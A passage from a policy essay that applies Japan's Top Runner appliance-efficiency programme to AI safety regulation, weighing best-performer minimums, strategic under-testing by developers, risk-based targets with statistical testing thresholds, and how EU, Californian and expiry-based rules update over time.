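| Oil-filled transformers | 1999–2006 | 30% | 13% |

According to bigEE, an energy-efficiency information service, 13 kinds of product improved by an average of 48%, compared with an expected 35%. But Siderius and Nakagami point out that manufacturers may have beaten the targets because the targets were too weak. Copying machines improved more than twice as much as officials expected, which suggests that the best copier of 1997 was a poor guide to what was possible. APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* also criticises the programme for encouraging small improvements over more innovative ones.

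Two features would work badly for AI. First, a manufacturer can sell an inefficient television if it also sells enough efficient ones, but a developer can't make up for one dangerous model by releasing three safe ones. Second, the targets take effect after 5.6 years on average, by which time several generations of frontier models would have been released and replaced.

### What a regulator could measure in AI

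Top Runner generally excludes products that have no agreed method for measuring efficiency, including many kinds of commercial equipment. The same rule would exclude most of AI safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to check compliance with such a limit.

Some narrower things can be measured, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter or how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. These measurements are useful but cover only part of the danger. For example, a model could refuse every request for help with a weapon while its weights are poorly protected against theft.

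The hours of outside testing in the earlier committee vote example are an even weaker measure. They measure effort, as if Congress had required carmakers to work on their engines for a set number of hours. A developer could meet the requirement with hundreds of easy, repetitive tests. The example is still useful for comparing ways of setting the required level, because the same incentives would apply to a better measure.

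### Applying the best-performer rule to five developers

The five developers do 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours of outside testing, and a majority vote among them gives a minimum of 200. If a regulator instead took the highest figure and made it compulsory after two years, the minimum would become 800 hours and four of the five would have to do more. The level that serves the public is 1,200 hours. The regulator could close the remaining gap by adding a margin for expected progress, as Japan does, or by repeating the process.

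The rule could make the most careful developer less careful, because the more it tests now, the more it will have to test later. If it increases its testing to 1,000 hours, it can't go back to 800 once the rule takes effect. It might do only 600 to keep the future minimum low, or do the full 800 and describe 200 of those hours as research.

A leading company that wants to burden its rivals has an incentive to exceed current practice, so that standards will require more of them. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) shows that this motive can make a company innovate more. Whirlpool, for example, invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency standards. An AI developer that can test cheaply might do 1,000 hours of testing so that its rivals would have to do the same.

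Amano studied which incentive was stronger among Japanese television manufacturers under Top Runner. Companies were more likely to hold back in markets with few competitors, or where competitors had similar costs. Frontier AI has few companies, and the largest probably pay similar amounts for testing, so a regulator should expect some of them to hold back.

*On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015) models two companies that know the efficiency of the more efficient product will become the minimum in the next period. The company that makes this product makes it less efficient at first, because a strict minimum would bring its rival's product closer to its own and push prices down. The table applies the paper's formulas to one set of invented figures, scaled so that the more efficient product scores 100 when there is no rule.

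| Efficiency score | No rule | Rule announced | Minimum in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | 100 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| Weaker product | 25 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Average of products sold | 62.5 | 45.8 | 79.2 |

The average over the two periods is 62.5, the same as without the rule. For energy, later savings make up for earlier waste, so the environment is no worse off overall, and consumers gain from lower prices. Catastrophic risk is different because extra caution in 2029 can't undo a catastrophe in 2027. The model has only two companies and one round of rule-making, so we can learn little about AI from its numbers. But it shows why a regulator should worry about the waiting period.

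One remedy is to base the first minimum standard on records from before the regulator announced the rule, since developers can't change what they have already done. This works only once, because developers will expect the next round.

### Setting the target by risk

A regulator could avoid rewarding developers for limiting their safety work by setting a target that doesn't depend on what any developer does. In the example, it would require 1,200 hours of testing from the start, so the leader would gain nothing by cutting its testing from 800 hours to 600. A better version would specify a result, such as a success rate below one in 1,000 for serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon.

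A legislature or a public body would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator would then need evidence that a model stayed within that limit. If testers made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded, they could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below one in 1,000. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a success. Both figures assume that the attempts resemble real attacks, but attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

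Other industries set targets too strict to test directly. Aviation regulators generally expect an aircraft's systems to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't fly a prototype for that long, so they estimate the risk from the measured failure rates of individual parts. An AI model has no such parts with known failure rates. For now, risk-based targets in AI would probably have to cover specific dangers and safeguards, because nobody can measure a model's total risk.

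The regulator must also be willing to enforce the target when nobody meets it. In Puller's model, a regulator may relax a standard if the industry hasn't found a cheap way to comply. If developers expect this, they again have an incentive to hold back and invest less. American carmakers did get their deadlines postponed. Banning every new AI model would be hard to sustain politically, so a regulator could make its threat more believable by restricting models that miss the target to a few supervised customers. It would also need advice from people who gain nothing from a delay. Outside evaluators and security companies could provide it, as Engelhard and the EPA's own engineers did in 1972.

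### How existing AI rules change over time

Existing AI rules mostly use weaker methods to keep up with the technology. The table compares four of them.

| Method | Who triggers a change | Can a developer block or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" wording in the EU code of practice | Nobody has to, because the duty changes as methods improve | It can argue that a weaker method is enough, or keep a better one secret |
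| Scheduled review of the EU code | The AI Office | It can't stop the review, but it can refuse to sign the new text |
| Annual recommendations under California's SB 53 | The state's Department of Technology, but only legislators can change the law | It can lobby legislators, and if they do nothing the law stays the same |
| Expiry of the EU code's role when a harmonised standard replaces it | The standards committee and the European Commission | Its employees on the committee can slow the work |

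The *Safety and Security Chapter* of the code says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". A developer may use something less advanced if that is enough to rule out systemic risk "conclusively". In ordinary use, "state of the art" can mean what most leading companies do, the best that any of them does, or the best that researchers have shown to work. For the five developers, these readings could set minimums of 200, 800 and 1,200 hours, respectively.

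German law has three phrases for how advanced a required precaution must be. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's constitutional court explained that "generally recognised rules of technology" refers to what most practitioners accept. "State of the art" refers to the most advanced techniques, even if most practitioners haven't adopted them. The strictest phrase, "state of science and technology", applied to nuclear plants. If science showed that a precaution was necessary but nobody could yet build it, the plant couldn't get a licence. Legislators who want to force the development of new AI safety technology could borrow the nuclear wording, but they would have to accept that some models might never reach the market.

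Publishing safety methods makes "state of the art" wording harder to weaken. If a developer publishes a good test and later stops using it, the AI Office can still point to the test.

Dastra, a compliance software company, says the code must be reviewed at least every two years. The first review could therefore come as late as the summer of 2027, when the models the code's drafters had in mind will be obsolete. Japan has a better rule for its Top Runner targets, which officials can review early if manufacturers meet them well before the deadline. The AI Office could also review the code early whenever a survey of company practice, like the one Stelling and colleagues did for the third draft, showed that every leading developer already met its requirements.

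California's annual recommendations concern SB 53's definitions, such as which developers the law covers. They can't raise a minimum level of safety, because the law doesn't set one. ARI proposes that a federal law should let an agency change such definitions itself, along with what a safety framework must contain and which incidents companies must report. The agency could act without a new vote in Congress, but developers would then have more reason to lobby it.

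Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, but the date matters less than what happens to the rule if they do nothing. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, so opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. An AI safety rule with the same design would reward developers for delaying its renewal.

A rule could become stricter by default. For example, a law could raise the testing minimum from 800 hours to 1,000 on a fixed date unless the regulator published evidence that the extra testing would be useless or harmful. Developers who opposed the increase would have to argue against it publicly before that date.
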